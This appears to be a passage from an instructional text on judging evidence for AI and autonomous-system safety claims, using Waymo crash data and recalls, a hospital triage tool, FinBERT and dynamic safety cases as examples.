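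Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has unusually good outcome data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Other researchers can check the results, because Waymo publishes the data and takes its crash counts from reports that the law requires.

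The human crash rate comes from police records, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison group is everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than existing traffic, but not that they outperform a sober, attentive driver. Waymo reports that a separate study of insurance claims found a similar reduction compared with newer cars, so vehicle age is unlikely to explain the difference.

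The 82% figure covers only surface streets, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Before releasing each configuration, Waymo argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash data, including the 82% figure, as a later check on that claim rather than as proof of it.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned problems that the crash comparison could not show. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo describes 13 occasions in April and May when its cars entered freeway construction zones. By 29 June, it had updated the software on every car that could operate without a driver. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California banned Waymo's cars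 from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

The recalls do not contradict the 82%. The incidents happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn ones. A claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes needs its own evidence. The 11 later incidents show that the June update did not eliminate the problem, but judging whether it became rarer requires knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

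Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour on surface streets. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Most such violations injure nobody, so they would hardly affect the injury rate. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed, because most of the violations came after it. A recall report is good evidence for the process claim that a company released a fix, but only later field data can show that the fix worked.

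Field data can also measure the wrong quantity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The first figure is evidence that programmers produce more code, but the second is better evidence that companies deliver more software. Neither establishes that users are better off, since the extra releases might be trivial. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it used logs of how many patients its triage tool sorted per hour to claim that patients were safer. It would need to know how many patients deteriorated in the waiting room after receiving a low urgency level.

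### When kinds of evidence conflict

When two sources seem to disagree, the team should first check whether they measure the same thing. Solozobov cites a 2026 study in which software project maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on SWE-bench. Both results can be right, because a maintainer may reject working code that is hard to read or doesn't suit the project.

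The next question is which source is closer to the claim. The automated score is closer to a claim that AI-written repairs pass a project's tests, while the maintainers' decisions are closer to a claim that projects can use the repairs as they are. By the same reasoning, the medical trial was better evidence of what patients achieve with a chatbot than the chatbot's score without users, and the developers' measured times were better evidence of speed than their estimates.

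Some conflicts need further investigation. Suppose the triage tool scores 92% on past cases, but nurses in the department change its urgency level for 200 of the next 1,000 patients. The nurses may have been wrong to change some of those levels, so the changes alone don't show that the tool is only 80% accurate. The hospital could ask two senior nurses to review the 200 cases without telling them which level came from the tool. If they prefer the department's level in 120 cases and the tool's in 50, and cannot agree on the other 30, then the tool was wrong for at least 120 of the 1,000 patients. Its accuracy was at most 88%, even if every level that the department's nurses left alone was right.

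The 92% is still correct for the past cases, but the hospital can no longer claim at least 90% for arriving patients. Averaging the two results would give 90%, which would seem to support the claim even though neither source does. The team should report both figures, withdraw or weaken the claim, and look for the cause of the difference, such as incomplete notes from busy shifts.

Evidence that is closer to the claim can still be too weak to settle it. Three complaints from patients whom the tool ranked too low concern real outcomes, but they are too few to estimate an error rate and leave out patients who didn't complain. They should not outweigh a large, well-designed test of average accuracy. But if the hospital had claimed that the tool *never* gives a heart attack patient the lowest urgency level, one confirmed complaint of this happening would refute the claim.

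### When evidence expires

A test result remains true of the version and cases that the team tested, but the team may no longer be justified in applying it to the current system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against assuming that evidence still holds after a material change to a system or its tasks.

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) proposes a two-stage method for keeping a fairness case up to date. While planning the system, a team from several disciplines and stakeholder groups agrees on the claims and the evidence each claim needs. Software then keeps collecting that evidence from automated tests and documents such as model cards, and records the results in logs that the team can link to the argument.

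Their example is FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. One claim is that it works fairly and accurately across regions. FinBERT's developers had reported 88% accuracy, but the model scored 57% on a collection of Indian financial news, where random guessing would score about 33%. The original result was therefore poor evidence for using the model in India. Part of the drop may come from differences in how people labelled the two collections, especially as the Indian one lacks information about how its creators gathered it.

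Sabuncuoglu and colleagues also applied three standard measures of fairness between groups and found no significant differences. A monitoring system that tracked only those measures would have reported no problem while the model misclassified 43% of the Indian articles. In one case, the model classified a report of a 97% fall in car registrations as positive with complete confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" didn't change the classification, so Sabuncuoglu and colleagues treated the error as a problem of reliability rather than fairness.

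The example is a walkthrough by the method's designers, so it does not show how well the method works in a company. Automated collection also suits some kinds of evidence better than others. Software can rerun a benchmark every night, but it cannot hold a new workshop or find out whether recently hired nurses understand the explanations. A dashboard could show this morning's accuracy beside survey results from two years ago, and a reviewer might assume both were current.

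A dynamic safety case is one that a developer updates along with the system. Lee and colleagues provide a template whose top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. To support this claim, the developer shows that it controlled the update and can reverse it, compares the new version with the old one, and tracks safety indicators against limits set in advance. The developer also dates each item of evidence and links it to the version it describes.

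The template should require a non-inferiority test, which would be safer than accepting an update when tests find "no statistically significant degradation". Lee and colleagues acknowledge practical obstacles, including the volume of live data and the difficulty of working out automatically which parts of an argument a change affects. Unannounced updates by suppliers are another obstacle. They matter for the tender case too, because its 2.8% result would need renewing if the supplier changed or replaced GPT-4o.

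For the triage tool, the hospital could decide in advance what each kind of change would require.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Benchmark, user study of decisions | Patients' concerns from the workshops |
| The department hires many agency nurses | Comprehension test, user study, survey | Benchmark score on the fixed cases |
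| The hospital rewrites the explanations | Comprehension test, user study, survey | Benchmark score, if the urgency levels are the same |
| A new disease changes who arrives | Benchmark on recent patients, user study | Survey of whether the explanations are clear |
| Two years pass without a known change | Survey, plus a sample of recent cases | Records of how the team designed the tool |

Renewing evidence involves a trade-off between how recent it is and how much of it there is. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few crashes for a precise comparison. The combined figure is good evidence of the service's overall record, but weaker evidence about the newest release, which may behave differently. Waymo relies on pre-release tests to support claims about that release.

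While some evidence is out of date, a team can narrow the context to conditions that the remaining evidence covers. Waymo did this in November by keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. Similarly, after a major update, the hospital could have nurses assign every urgency level while the tool runs in the background, then compare the two sets of levels before letting the new version affect patients.
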